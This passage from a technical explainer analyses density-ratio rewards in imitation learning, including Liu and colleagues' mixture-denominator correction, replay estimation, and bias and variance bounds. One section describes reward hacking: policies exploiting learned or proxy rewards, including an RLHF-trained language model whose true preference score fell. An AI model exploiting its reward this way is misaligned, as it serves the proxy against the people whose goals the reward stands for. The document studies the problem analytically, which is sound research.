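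If the true reward is time spent over the road, this learner loses a tenth of it. Swamy and colleagues prove that the loss in such a task is on the order of H/√N with some constant probability, where H is the number of steps and N is the number of demonstrations. Their proof counts only imbalances of at least four standard deviations, which are very rare, but the same algebra works for imbalances of one standard deviation or more. Behavioural cloning has no difficulty with this task, because the demonstrations show the expert taking the same action in both states.

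The plain ratio reward would not make this mistake in its exact form, which reduces to cloning, but it can when the reward is frozen. Suppose the learner already copies the expert perfectly and each time step has its own density estimate. After the first step, the ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 over the road and 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 over the trees. Starting over the trees, the expert's action has a reward of about 1 and leads to an average of 1.0 per step afterwards, while the wrong action has a reward of 0 and leads to 1.1 per step. The wrong action therefore earns more total reward in flights of more than 11 steps.

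The remedy that Swamy and colleagues propose, replay estimation, uses a simulator to average out the chance events. It has three stages:

- The learner splits the demonstrations in half, clones a policy from the first half, and runs the clone in the simulator many times.
- It keeps these simulated visits as long as the clone stays in states where it probably knows the expert's action. For everything else, it uses the visits in the second half of the real demonstrations.
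- It runs an ordinary matching method against the combined estimate.

In the drone example, the clone knows the right action in both states, so thousands of simulated flights bring the estimate close to 50%.

For tasks with a limited number of states and a deterministic expert, the worst-case loss grows as H²/N for cloning and H/√N for matching, where H is the number of steps and N is the number of demonstrations. Replay estimation achieves the smaller of H^1.5/N and H/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of states. With 1,000 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, these formulas give 100 for cloning, 10 for matching and about 3 for replay estimation.

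Swamy and colleagues also tested replay estimation on simulated walking and hopping robots, with tasks of about 1,000 steps and at most 20 demonstrations. In one nearly deterministic task with 12 demonstrations, replay estimation came close to the expert's score, while plain matching barely improved. On the tasks with added noise, its advantage shrank after they tuned the baseline further and fixed bugs in their own code, but it remained significant.

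Replay estimation could provide a smoother sample of expert states for estimating the plain ratio reward. It would not fix the near-zero denominator or a density model of the wrong shape. A single Gaussian fitted to any number of simulated flights around the obstacle would still peak on the obstacle.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Any reward that a program learns from data and then maximises can fail in a similar way. Training makes the error small on average over the states in the data, but maximising the reward moves the policy to other states. For example, suppose an estimated reward is correct except in one state, where the estimate is 100 and the true reward is 0. If one in a million steps in the training data falls in that state, the mean squared error is 100²/1,000,000 = 0.01. A policy that stays in that state gets an estimated reward of 100 per step, but its true reward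 is 0.

The estimate would look accurate if we checked it against the true reward on the same data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in *Correlated Proxies* that if the mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the two rewards have a correlation of at least 1 − ε. If the variance is 1, the correlation in the example is at least 0.99.

They also maximised imperfect rewards in five simulated environments. In each, the imperfect reward correlated with the true reward over the behaviour of a reasonable base policy, yet unrestrained training ended with a lower true reward than the base policy had. In traffic control, the designers used high average speed as a stand-in for short journeys. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380.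 People had written the reward by hand in four of the five environments, so only the fifth, a language model trained on a learned model of human preferences, tests a learned reward. There, a larger preference model served as the true reward, and its score fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows how much damage a given error can do. If the mean squared error on the training data is ε, the average error over a new policy's visits is at most

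√(Cε)

where C is the average, over those visits, of the new policy's density divided by the density of the data. In the example above, C is a million for the policy that stays in the bad state, and √(1,000,000 × 0.01) = 100, which is exactly the error that this policy exploits.

Several recent papers on learned rewards reach the same conclusion. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes such a factor as amplifying the reward model's error when the policy enters regions rare in the training data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret, the shortfall from the best achievable policy, with a similar factor and notes that it may be infinite. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that dependence on this factor is unavoidable in the worst case. For any learning method, there is a true reward for which regret must be on the order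 of √(Cε), plus a term for limited data.

When the data include every state and action, a low enough error guarantees a low regret. C cannot then exceed one divided by the smallest density in the data, so shrinking ε eventually makes √(Cε) small. In the example, the mean squared error would have to fall from 0.01 to 0.000001 to keep the average error below 1. If the data miss some states, no value of ε is small enough, because the error in those states is not included in the average.

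Limiting how far the policy moves also helps. Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty that grows with C, and with a well-chosen penalty strength, the true reward rose above that of the base policy in all five environments.

The plain ratio reward is more exposed to this problem than most learned rewards. An ordinary reward model may overestimate or underestimate the reward in states that are rare in its data, and the policy has to find the overestimated ones. The plain ratio reward divides by the density of the learner's own data, so it is high wherever those data are scarce and the estimated expert density is not equally small. This draws the learner to the states where the estimate is least reliable.

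## What changes when the reward is divided by a mixture of the two densities?

To keep the denominator away from zero, Liu and colleagues add some of the expert's own state density to it. The corrected reward is

r_α(s,a) = ρ_e(s,a) / [αρ_e(s) + (1 − α)ρ_π(s)]

where the mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1. Because ρ_e(s,a) = ρ_e(s) π_e(a|s), this is the expert's action probability multiplied by a weight that depends only on the state:

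r_α(s,a) = w_α(s) π_e(a|s), with w_α(s) = ρ_e(s) / [αρ_e(s) + (1 − α)ρ_π(s)]

Dividing the top and bottom of the weight by ρ_π(s) expresses it through the density ratio t(s):

w_α = t / (αt + 1 − α)

At α = 0, the weight is t, which gives the plain ratio reward. At α = 0.5, the value Liu and colleagues suggest, the denominator is the simple average of the two densities. At α = 1, the learner's density drops out and the reward is π_e(a|s).

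In *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011), Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues had already proposed the same weight, which they called the relative density ratio, for comparing two sets of samples. Liu and colleagues do not cite them.

### A ceiling on the state weight

The weight also equals 1/[α + (1 − α)/t]. As t grows, (1 − α)/t shrinks towards zero, so the weight rises towards 1/α but never exceeds it.

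| Density ratio t | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 2.00 | 1.11 |

In Liu and colleagues' example, two states have plain ratios of 10 and 20. At α = 0.5 their weights are 1.82 and 1.90, so the second is 5% larger than the first instead of 100% larger. The ratio of 13 billion in the tail of the learner's narrow Gaussian becomes 2.

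Below t = 1, the correction raises the weight. Liu and colleagues describe the corrected ratio as close to the original when the original is low. At α = 0.5 the corrected ratio is nearly double the original for small t, though the absolute difference is tiny. The difference matters more at α = 0.9, where a learner that spends 100 times as long in a state as the expert still receives 9% of the normal reward.

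The ceiling follows from an interpretation that Tiao, Klein and colleagues (2021) give in *BORE*. If we draw a state s from the expert with probability α and from the learner otherwise, then by Bayes' rule the probability that s came from the expert is αw_α(s). This probability is at most 1, so w_α(s) is at most 1/α.

When α is below 1, the weight rises with t, since its slope, (1 − α)/(αt + 1 − α)², is positive. The correction therefore compresses the differences between states without changing their order. The neglected workshop and the nearly empty cupboard, which both had a ratio of 300, now have a weight of 1.99. In the obstacle example, the badly fitted Gaussian gave a ratio of about 50,000 at the obstacle and 0.12 on the safe path. The corrected weights are 2.0 and 0.21, so the obstacle still looks more than nine times as good as the safe path.

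This compression makes no difference when only the location of the highest ratio matters. Tiao and colleagues, for example, study Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. Their search picks the point with the highest ratio, and the exact plain and relative ratios peak at the same point. A reinforcement learner adds up rewards along a path, so their sizes matter too. Suppose it can give up 50 ordinary steps, worth about 1 each, for one step in a state with a plain ratio of 300. Ignoring discounting, it gains a lot from this trade under the plain ratio but loses a lot under the relative ratio, which gives that step a reward of only 1.99. If the learner can stay in that state, though, it collects 1.99 on every later step and makes up the loss after about 50 steps.

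The ceiling on the state weight applies to the whole reward only if the other factor, π_e(a|s), is at most 1. This holds for discrete actions, where π_e(a|s) is a probability, but for continuous actions it is a probability density and can be arbitrarily high. For example, if a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 is fitted to the expert's torque, the density peaks at about 40, and the reward at α = 0.5 can reach 80. These values depend on the units used to measure torque.

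Estimating ρ_e(s,a) and ρ_e(s) separately can weaken the ceiling further. If the learner fits ρ̂_e(s,a) with wider kernels than ρ̂_e(s), then ρ̂_e(s,a) can shrink much more slowly with distance from the data. The quotient of the two estimates, which stands in for π_e(a|s), then grows without limit, as the ratio of a wide Gaussian to a narrow one does.

### The expert is still the best policy

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers only the plain ratio reward. A similar result holds for the corrected reward, though it needs a different proof. As before, assume exact densities, discrete actions and a deterministic expert. A policy that receives the reward calculated from its own density earns on average

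J_α(π) = Σ_s ρ_π(s) w_α(s) Σ_a π(a|s) π_e(a|s)

In a state that both policies visit, the product at the front is

ρ_π(s) w_α(s) = 1 / [α/ρ_π(s) + (1 − α)/ρ_e(s)]

This is a weighted harmonic mean of the two densities. If either density is zero, the product is zero too.

A weighted harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary weighted mean, which here is αρ_π(s) + (1 − α)ρ_e(s). Over all states, these ordinary means sum to α + (1 − α) = 1. The inner sum over actions is also at most 1, so no policy can score above 1. The expert scores exactly 1, because its state density is ρ_e and it always takes the expert's action.

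For α strictly between 0 and 1, the two kinds of mean are equal only when the two densities are equal. A learner can therefore score 1 only if it visits every state as often as the expert does and always takes the expert's action there. Theorem 2 already gives this result for α = 0.

An identity from Yamada and colleagues confirms this and adds something useful. They measure the gap between two distributions by PE_α, half the average squared difference between w_α and 1, where the average is over the mixture. It is zero only if the distributions are equal. They show that the average of w_α over the expert's states is 1 + 2PE_α. The average over the mixture is always 1, so we can solve for the average over the learner's states, which gives

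J_α(π) ≤ 1 − [2α/(1 − α)] PE_α

When α = 0, the last term vanishes and the learner's score does not depend on which of the expert's states it visits most, as we saw when the plain reward reduced to cloning. When α is above zero, the learner loses reward for being in the wrong states, even if it always acts correctly in the states the expert visits.

For example, the robot that occasionally waits and the robot that occasionally gets stuck in the storeroom both score 0.990 under the plain reward. At α = 0.5, the first still scores 0.990, but the second scores 0.947.

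The correction also removes the division by zero in states that only the expert visits. For the robot that moves from the dock to the shelf and then waits forever, the plain formula gave 0.668, but the real average reward was 0.369. With the correction at α = 0.5, both are 0.157.

Dividing by the mixture reduces the problem with experts that vary their actions in some cases, but doesn't eliminate it. At the pillar, where left and right lead to the same place, always choosing the side the expert takes more often still scores higher than copying the expert. In the version with two separate rooms, the plain reward had no optimal policy. At α = 0.5, the optimal policy goes right about 39% of the time, close to the expert's 40%.

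However, the dependence on state density creates a new incentive to spend less time in states where the expert's actions are harder to predict. Suppose the expert divides its time equally between two places. In one, its most common action has a probability of 0.6, and in the other it always does the same thing. A learner that can divide its time freely is indifferent between the places at α = 0. At α = 0.5 it does best by spending only 37% of its time in the less predictable place, and at α = 1 it should avoid that place altogether. The same can happen with a deterministic expert if the classifier is less certain in some states than in others.

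### At α = 1, the reward is a guess about the expert's action

With α = 1, the reward becomes π̂_e(a|s), which does not depend on the learner. It therefore never needs updating, and the learner's near-zero density can no longer inflate it. However, setting α = 1 also removes the penalty for visiting the wrong states, because the harmonic mean reduces to ρ_π(s), which sums to 1 whatever states the learner visits.

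The reward now depends entirely on a guess at the expert's action, even where the expert has left little or no data. In the storeroom the true conditional probability is 0/0, so a classifier has to extrapolate. If it confidently picks some action there, a robot that takes this action receives a reward of 1 on every step. The robot that enters the storeroom then scores 0.991, slightly more than the 0.990 of the robot that merely waits now and then. Values of α just below 1 have a milder form of the same weakness. At α = 0.99, a state where the learner spends 100 times as long as the expert still has a weight of 0.50.

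A fixed reward can avoid this if it is zero outside the demonstrations. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) analyses a reward of 1 for each state-action pair in the demonstrations and 0 for all others. The robot that enters the storeroom gets no reward there and scores 0.908, while the one that waits scores 0.990.

For a deterministic expert, Ciosek proves that a learner maximising this reward comes close to the expert's state-action density, given enough demonstrations. The proof relies on the expert's behaviour having a limited mixing time τ, roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on the current one. If the learner agrees with the demonstrations on all but a fraction κ of its steps, each disagreement can disturb only a limited number of later steps. Its loss under any true reward between 0 and 1 is then at most κ(1 + 4τ).

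With 100 states, a mixing time of 5 steps and an allowed error of 0.1, the theorem requires a billion demonstrated pairs. It also assumes that both policies can reach every state from every other and do not move in a strict cycle, so it does not directly cover the ring of rooms. Ciosek expects that a more complicated proof could handle such cycles. No proof could extend the theorem to experts that vary their actions, because every fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

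### A frozen reward can still send the learner away

Like Theorem 2, this optimality proof does not cover a frozen reward. An invented two-state task illustrates what can go wrong.

An episode starts in state A with probability 0.99 and in state B with probability 0.01. In either state the learner can stay or cross to the other. The expert always stays, so its densities are 0.99 in A and 0.01 in B. The learner at first stays in A but leaves B at once, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its density in B is only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The first row below gives the rewards for staying. Crossing always earns zero, because the expert never crosses.

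| Learner's policy | Density in A | Density in B | Plain reward in A | Plain reward in B | Reward in A at α = 0.5 | Reward in B at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in A, leaves B | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 1.98 |
| Leaves A, stays in B | 0.0099 | 0.9901 | 100 | 0.010 | 1.98 | 0.020 |

Both rewards encourage the learner to stay in B more often, as it should, but they also encourage it to leave A. At α = 0.5, staying in A forever gives a total discounted reward of 0.995/(1 − 0.99) = 99.5. Crossing to B gives nothing for one step and then 1.98 per step, for a total of 0.99 × 198 = 196. Under the plain reward, the totals are 99 for staying and 9,900 for crossing. In both cases, the learner does best by going to B and staying there.

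This new policy has the densities in the second row, so the refreshed reward now favours A just as strongly. The best response is to return to A, which is the policy the learner started with. A learner that fully solves each frozen problem will therefore alternate between these two policies forever and never find the expert's policy. The expert's policy would be stable, because at its densities staying earns 1 in both states and the learner has no reason to cross.

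Lee and colleagues observed a similar cycle with their logarithmic reward in a small simulated grid. When they did not average over past policies, the policy and the density model alternated between the left and right halves of the grid.

The correction reduces the reward in B by a factor of 50 but does not prevent the cycle. Crossing takes the learner only one step out of an effective horizon of about 100, so it is worthwhile if the reward in B is about 1% higher than in A. The two rewards are closer than that only if the mixing weight α is above about 0.99, which gives almost the fixed reward of α = 1. For other discount factors, the threshold in this task is roughly 2 − 1/γ. At γ = 0.6 the threshold is 0.33, so α = 0.5 is enough for the learner to reach the expert's policy in one update, while with the plain reward it still cycles.

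The same difficulty appears when we compare the frozen reward with the real benefit of spending more time in a state. More time there earns more reward but lowers the reward per step, and the frozen reward leaves out this second effect. For a learner that already takes the expert's action in state s, the derivative of its score with respect to ρ_π(s) is αw_α(s)², whereas the frozen reward is w_α(s).

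With the plain reward, the real benefit is zero in every state, however large the frozen ratio is. With the mixture reward at α = 0.5 and t = 100, the real benefit is 1.96 and the frozen reward is 1.98, so the frozen reward is almost right. Where the densities match, the real benefit is 0.5 and the frozen reward is 1. Dividing by the mixture makes the frozen reward much more accurate in neglected states, but the learner can still overshoot once it starts spending more time there.

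### Smaller steps may damp the cycle

A practical learner rarely solves a frozen problem completely. Policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning, evaluates the current policy and then switches to the better action in each state, assuming that the current policy resumes afterwards. In the two-state task, the starting policy would return from B immediately, so crossing from A is worth 97.5 against 99.5 for staying. In B, staying for one step is worth 99.5 against 98.5 for leaving. One round therefore produces the expert's policy. A second round with the same frozen reward takes the new policy into account. Under that policy, B gives a reward of 1.98 per step indefinitely, so the learner switches to crossing from A. The plain reward has the same effect in both rounds.

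If the policy changes gradually, the correction gives the learner more time before this happens. Suppose the learner slowly lowers its probability of leaving B while the first reward stays frozen. Crossing from A becomes worthwhile once that probability falls below 98% under the plain reward, but only once it falls below 33% under the corrected reward with α = 0.5.

Refreshing the reward along the way helps but does not remove the incentive. If the learner refreshes the corrected reward at the point where it leaves B 10% of the time, crossing from A is still worth 104.5, compared with 99.5 for staying.

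The corrected reward also changes less when the policy changes slightly. If the learner's density in B doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the plain reward there falls from 100 to 50, while the corrected reward at α = 0.5 falls from 1.98 to 1.96. Where the two densities are nearly equal, a 1% change in their ratio changes the plain reward by about 1% and the corrected reward by about (1 − α)%.

This sensitivity matters in mean field games, which model large populations whose members respond to the distribution of everyone's behaviour. In *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, Guo and Laurière (2026) examine repeated best responses to a frozen distribution. This process is mathematically close to a learner repeatedly responding to its own frozen density. They note that it can fail to converge when a small change in the distribution causes a large change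 in the best response. One remedy is damping, which moves the distribution only a fraction η of the way to the new response each time.

Guo and Laurière prove that damping makes the iteration converge geometrically under two conditions on the residual, the difference between the current distribution and the response to it. When the distribution changes, the residual must change in broadly the same direction, at a rate of at least m, and by at most M times as much as the distribution. The result holds for any η up to 1 and below 2m/M².

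One illustration is a population choosing between two actions. If an action becomes less rewarding as more people choose it, as on a congested road, the population always settles when the steps are small enough. If it becomes more rewarding, as with a fashion, in some cases no amount of damping stabilises the balanced state.

The corrected reward is like the congested road, because spending more time in a state lowers the reward there. In Guo and Laurière's example, the population chooses by a softmax, which gives better actions a higher probability instead of always taking the best. The step size η is then safe below 2/(1 + β/2τ), where β is the reward's sensitivity to crowding and τ is how random the choice is. If β/2τ is 10, η must be below 0.18. Halving the sensitivity raises this limit to 0.33.

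By analogy, it seems plausible that α = 0.5 would let a learner take larger steps without oscillating. The example doesn't prove this for imitation, because it has only one state, and the full best responses in the two-state task jump, which violates the second condition.

Another option is to calculate the reward from the average density of all the learner's policies so far. In the two-state task, the learner then goes to B for one round and to A for almost a hundred rounds, until the average density in B has fallen to about 0.01. Staying then earns about 1 in both states, and the best response in the next round is the expert's policy.

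At that point, the average itself has nearly the right state densities, but it is not a good imitator because it leaves B at once in about 99% of the episodes that start there. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that the average of successive policies converges for any objective that is convex in the state-action density, even when the last policy does not. Their proof derives the reward from the gradient of that objective. The frozen corrected reward is not the gradient of J_α because it leaves out how the learner's density affects the reward, so the theorem does not directly apply.

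Liu and colleagues do not prove that their algorithm converges. They use SAC on Pendulum and PPO on a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. SAC adds a bonus for random actions, and PPO limits how far each update moves the policy. Both features should help prevent cycling, though the long gaps between refreshes on Pendulum allow more overshooting.

Other work also controls the reward updates. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) attributes much of the instability of adversarial methods to learning a reward against a policy that is nearly a best response. Its method instead keeps each reward update within a trust region and guarantees that the gap between learner and expert shrinks at every step.

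*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an adversarial method that comes closer to dividing by the mixture. The method penalises the square of its learned reward, averaged over a mixture of the two state-action densities. It updates the reward gradually, and a further penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy. With K practice episodes and N demonstrations, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

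The guarantee becomes weaker when the mixture is close to either pure density. With a penalty strength of 1, the factor multiplying the error from limited demonstrations is 4.5 for an equal mixture and 102 when the expert's share is 1%. The error from limited practice is inflated in the same way when the learner's share is very small. The result applies to the average of all the policies and to an objective that includes both penalties, so it does not guarantee the same rate for imitation itself. Zhou and colleagues use the mixture to weight a penalty, not as the denominator of a ratio, so their proof does not cover Liu and colleagues' reward.

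## What does the mixture cost in bias and save in variance?

Liu and colleagues write that the reward estimate has low bias and high variance when the mixing weight α is near 0, and high bias and low variance when α is near 1. They do not calculate either quantity. To do so, we need to decide what the reward is an estimate of. The natural choice is the plain ratio reward, so we need to find how far w_α(s) lies from the density ratio t(s) in each state, and how much it fluctuates.

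### The gap between the two ratios

Suppose that the learner knows both densities exactly. The bias in a state is then

t − w_α = t − t/(αt + 1 − α) = αt(t − 1)/(αt + 1 − α)

This gap is zero when t = 1, where the learner visits the state as often as the expert. It is also zero at t = 0 and negative in between, where at α = 0.5 the correction raises the weight by at most 0.17. Above t = 1 the gap is positive and grows without bound. At α = 0.5 it is 0.67 when t = 2, 8.2 when t = 10 and 98 when t = 100. A larger α widens the gap in every state where t is neither 0 nor 1, so Liu and colleagues are right about the bias when the densities are exact.

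The bias is largest in the states that the learner neglects, and some of those states deserve a high reward. The expert spends 30% of its time in the neglected workshop and the learner spends 0.1%. In another room, the shares are 1% and 0.01%. The plain ratios are 300 and 100, so the workshop gets three times the weight. At α = 0.5, the weights are almost equal, at 1.993 and 1.980, and a learner that is slightly closer to the less important room will probably go there first. A smaller α preserves more of the difference. At α = 0.01, the weights are 75 and 50.

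Averaged over the learner's own steps, however, the bias equals [2α/(1 − α)] PE_α, which is the corrected reward's penalty for having the wrong state densities. This penalty is useful for imitation, so a large departure from the plain ratio isn't necessarily an error.

### Estimating the ratios by counting

Variance arises when the learner has to estimate its own density. Suppose the expert's density in a state is known to be 0.01, and the learner records 10,000 states and counts how often this state occurs.

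| Visits counted | Estimated learner density | Plain ratio | Relative ratio at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 50 | 1.96 |

A learner whose true density is 0.0001 makes one visit on average. If the recorded states are independent draws, it makes no visits 37% of the time, one visit 37% of the time and two visits 18% of the time. The relative ratio then has a standard deviation of about 0.02. The plain ratio is infinite whenever there are no visits, so its average is infinite too. In this example, α = 0 gives an infinite bias as well as a high variance, contrary to what Liu and colleagues' description suggests. Consecutive states of a real learner are correlated, which usually makes the counts vary more than independent draws would.

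Their description becomes accurate with more data. If the learner records a million states, it visits this one about 100 times, give or take 10. The estimated plain ratio is then about 100, give or take 10, while the relative ratio is still 1.98.

The stability has a simple explanation. Let n be the number of visits the learner made, and m the number that the expert would make in the same number of steps. At α = 0.5, the relative ratio is

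w = 2m/(m + n)

The denominator is the learner's visit count plus m imaginary visits. Here m is 100, so one real visit more or less barely changes the denominator. For other values of α, the number of imaginary visits is αm/(1 − α), which is about 11 at α = 0.1.

This also shows that the correction gives little protection in states that both the expert and the learner rarely visit. In a state with an expert density of one in a million, m is only 0.01. If the learner never visits the state, the weight is 2. If it visits once, the weight is 0.02. The correction limits the size of the reward, but a single chance visit still changes it a hundredfold. More generally, where the learner's density is close to zero, a small error in that density changes the weight by (1 − α)/(α²ρ_e) times the error, which is 2/ρ_e at α = 0.5, so the weight is most sensitive in the states that the expert visits least.

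Continuous densities have the same weakness in their tails. Suppose the expert and the learner both follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the correct weight is 1 everywhere. At α = 0.5, the weight at x = 4 is 1.71 if the learner's fitted standard deviation is 0.9, and 0.43 if it is 1.1. Near the centre, the same errors change the weight by only about 5%.

Errors in the expert's estimated density matter as much as errors in the learner's, because w_α depends only on the ratio of the two. The derivative of w_α with respect to log t is w_α(1 − αw_α), which is at most 1/(4α). At α = 0.5, a 1% error in the ratio therefore changes the weight by at most about 0.005. The change stays small where the density estimates are accurate to a few per cent, but in the tails they can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

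The correction also can't improve the ranking of states, because it preserves their order. Take the two neglected states again, with plain ratios of 300 and 100, and suppose the learner records 10,000 states. On average, it visits the more important one about ten times and the less important one about once. In the 37% of cases where it never visits the less important state, both rewards rank that state higher, but the corrected reward makes the error smaller. The plain reward is infinite for the less important state and about 300 for the other, while the corrected reward is 2.000 for the less important state and about 1.993 for the other.

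### A limit on the variance

Since w_α lies between 0 and 1/α, its variance has a limit too. Popoviciu's inequality bounds the variance of any quantity confined to an interval by a quarter of the interval's squared length, so

Var(w_α) ≤ 1/(4α²)

The upper bound on the variance, 1/(4α²), is 25 at α = 0.1, 1 at α = 0.5 and 0.31 at α = 0.9. It holds even for poor density estimates, provided that the same ρ̂_e(s) appears in the numerator and denominator. With discrete actions, the bound also applies to the whole reward, because multiplying by a probability keeps the reward within the same interval.

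The weight's variance reaches this limit only if the weight is 0 half the time and 1/α the other half. The state that the expert visits once in a million steps can come close to the limit if the learner is about as likely to miss it as to visit it. Elsewhere the limit is usually far above the actual variance. At α = 1, for example, the limit is 0.25, but the weight is always 1, so its variance is 0.

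"Variance" here can mean the sampling error in a single state, as in the table of counts, or the spread of the weight from state to state, which remains even when the densities are exact. The spread determines how noisy the average reward is over a limited number of steps. For the earlier learner, whose positions follow a Gaussian half as wide as the expert's, the table below gives the spread over the states this learner visits and the weight's mean absolute difference from the plain ratio.

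| α | Standard deviation of w_α | Average gap from the plain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Most of the reduction in spread comes from a small amount of mixing. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 makes an infinite spread finite. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the remaining spread by two thirds but doubles the average gap. The densities in this example are exact, so the spread contains no estimation error. It reflects which states the learner neglects, and very little of that information is left at α = 0.9.

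### Estimating the relative ratio directly

Yamada and colleagues proposed the relative density ratio because its ceiling makes it easier to estimate. Their method, RuLSIF (relative unconstrained least-squares importance fitting), never estimates either density. It fits a function g(s) to w_α(s) by minimising the squared error, averaged over the mixture of the two distributions. This looks impossible without knowing w_α, but expanding the square leaves

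(α/2) E_{ρ_e}[g²] + ((1 − α)/2) E_{ρ_π}[g²] − E_{ρ_e}[g] + constant

The last average comes from the cross term. Multiplying w_α by the mixture density gives ρ_e, which removes the unknown ratio, so all three averages can be estimated from samples. In RuLSIF, g is a weighted sum of Gaussian functions, one centred on each sample from the numerator's distribution. Yamada and colleagues add a small penalty on large weights, then find the best weights by solving a system of linear equations.

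One illustration of the method uses 300 samples from each of two distributions. The numerator is always a standard Gaussian. The denominator is the same Gaussian, a narrower one, a wider one, one with a shifted mean, or one in which 5% of the samples come from a second cluster. For the narrower and shifted denominators, the true ratio at α = 0 grows without limit in the tails. At α = 0.5 and 0.95 it is bounded and smoother, and the fitted curves generally follow it more closely as α rises. The comparison inherently favours a large α, because the ratio becomes nearly constant as α approaches 1 and is then easy to fit.

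The theory supports the same pattern. Yamada and colleagues study how quickly an estimate of the divergence PE_α approaches its true value. For the better of their two estimators in large samples, the leading error is proportional to

c × max w_α / √n

where n is the size of the smaller sample and c measures how much w_α varies under the two distributions. At α = 0 the largest ratio can be infinite, and the result then promises nothing. For α above zero it is at most 1/α.

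A further result concerns a model with a fixed number of parameters that can represent the true relative ratio exactly. In large samples, the variance of the same divergence estimator is at most

M²/n + α²M⁴/(4n) + (1 − α)²M⁴/(4n′)

where M is the largest value of w_α, and n and n′ are the two sample sizes. If the samples are equally large and M is 1/α, this comes to 2,150/n at α = 0.1, 6/n at α = 0.5 and 1.4/n at α = 0.95. Most of the improvement again comes well before α reaches 1. The variance also doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has, so a complex model shouldn't overfit when it estimates the divergence.

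These results don't apply directly to Liu and colleagues' reward, mainly because they concern the divergence, which is a single average over all the samples, whereas reinforcement learning requires the ratio in each state. Yamada and colleagues state that the protection against overfitting does not extend to the ratio. A complex model does overfit the ratio, but the errors cancel when they are averaged into a divergence.

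The other reason is that Liu and colleagues fit the densities separately. With a finite number of states and no smoothing, this makes no difference. If g can take any value in each state, the value that minimises RuLSIF's objective is the expert's observed frequency divided by the mixture of the two observed frequencies. Counting visits to each state gives the same ratio. With continuous states, the two methods can differ a lot. Both of Liu and colleagues' test tasks have continuous states, and they fit a single Gaussian to each state density.

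In the obstacle example, the correct weights at α = 0.5 are 1 at the obstacle and 0.67 on the safe path, but the fitted Gaussian gives 2.0 and 0.21. Convergence results don't help here because the Gaussian has the wrong shape.

The methods also differ far from the data. When the learner's fitted Gaussian is narrower than the expert's, Liu and colleagues' weight approaches its maximum of 1/α in the tails. RuLSIF's estimate falls to zero far from the expert's states, because its bumps are all centred on the expert's samples. That is a poor estimate of the true ratio in the tails, but would probably make a safer reward.

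Yamada and colleagues also assume that the samples are independent draws from two fixed distributions. An imitation learner's states come in sequences, and their distribution changes whenever the policy does. Using RuLSIF inside Liu and colleagues' loop would therefore fix the problem with estimating the densities separately, but the reward would still have no guarantee.

### The same mixture in importance sampling

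Statisticians had used this kind of denominator long before in importance sampling, which weights samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another, the target. A few very large weights can make the estimate unreliable. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends drawing a fraction λ of the samples from the target itself. The sampling density is then a mixture that includes λ times the target density, so no weight can exceed 1/λ.

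He tests this on a standard Gaussian target by estimating the probability of exceeding 2.326, which is 1%, from 40 samples at a time. The original sampling distribution is therefore a Gaussian centred on 2.326. The table gives the mean squared error of the basic estimator, with the tail probability measured in percentage points.

| Share of samples from the target | Error for the tail probability | Error for the target's mean |
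|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.068 | 16.4 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.031 |
| 100% | 2.475 | 0.025 |

Without the mixture, the samples estimate the tail very well but are useless for estimating the mean. A 10% share reduces the error in the mean by a factor of about 170 and raises the tail error by only a tenth, while a 50% share nearly doubles the tail error. Hesterberg generally uses shares between 10% and 50%, with larger shares for harder problems, and finds that the exact value matters little unless it is close to zero.

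Hesterberg changes both the sampling distribution and the denominator, so the weights are correct for the samples and the basic estimate has no bias. In imitation learning, Liu and colleagues change only the denominator and still draw the learner's states from ρ_π. If they instead averaged the reward over the mixture of expert and learner states, the mixture density would cancel, leaving the cloning objective.

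A closer parallel is the correction that Metelli, Russo and Restelli propose in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. They want to predict how well one policy would perform from data that another policy collected, so they can't choose the sampling distribution. They replace the plain weight ω with

ω/(1 − λ + λω)

which is the relative density ratio with λ in place of α. As in Liu and colleagues' method, the data still come from the original distribution, so the correction introduces a bias.

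Suppose the quantity being averaged always lies between −1 and 1, and let I₂ be the average squared plain weight over the data. Metelli and colleagues prove that the bias is at most λI₂ and that the variance of an average over n samples is at most I₂/n. The bias bound rises in proportion to λ, but the variance bound doesn't fall as λ rises. When I₂ is finite, the plain weight already has finite variance, and the correction mainly helps by ruling out extreme errors.

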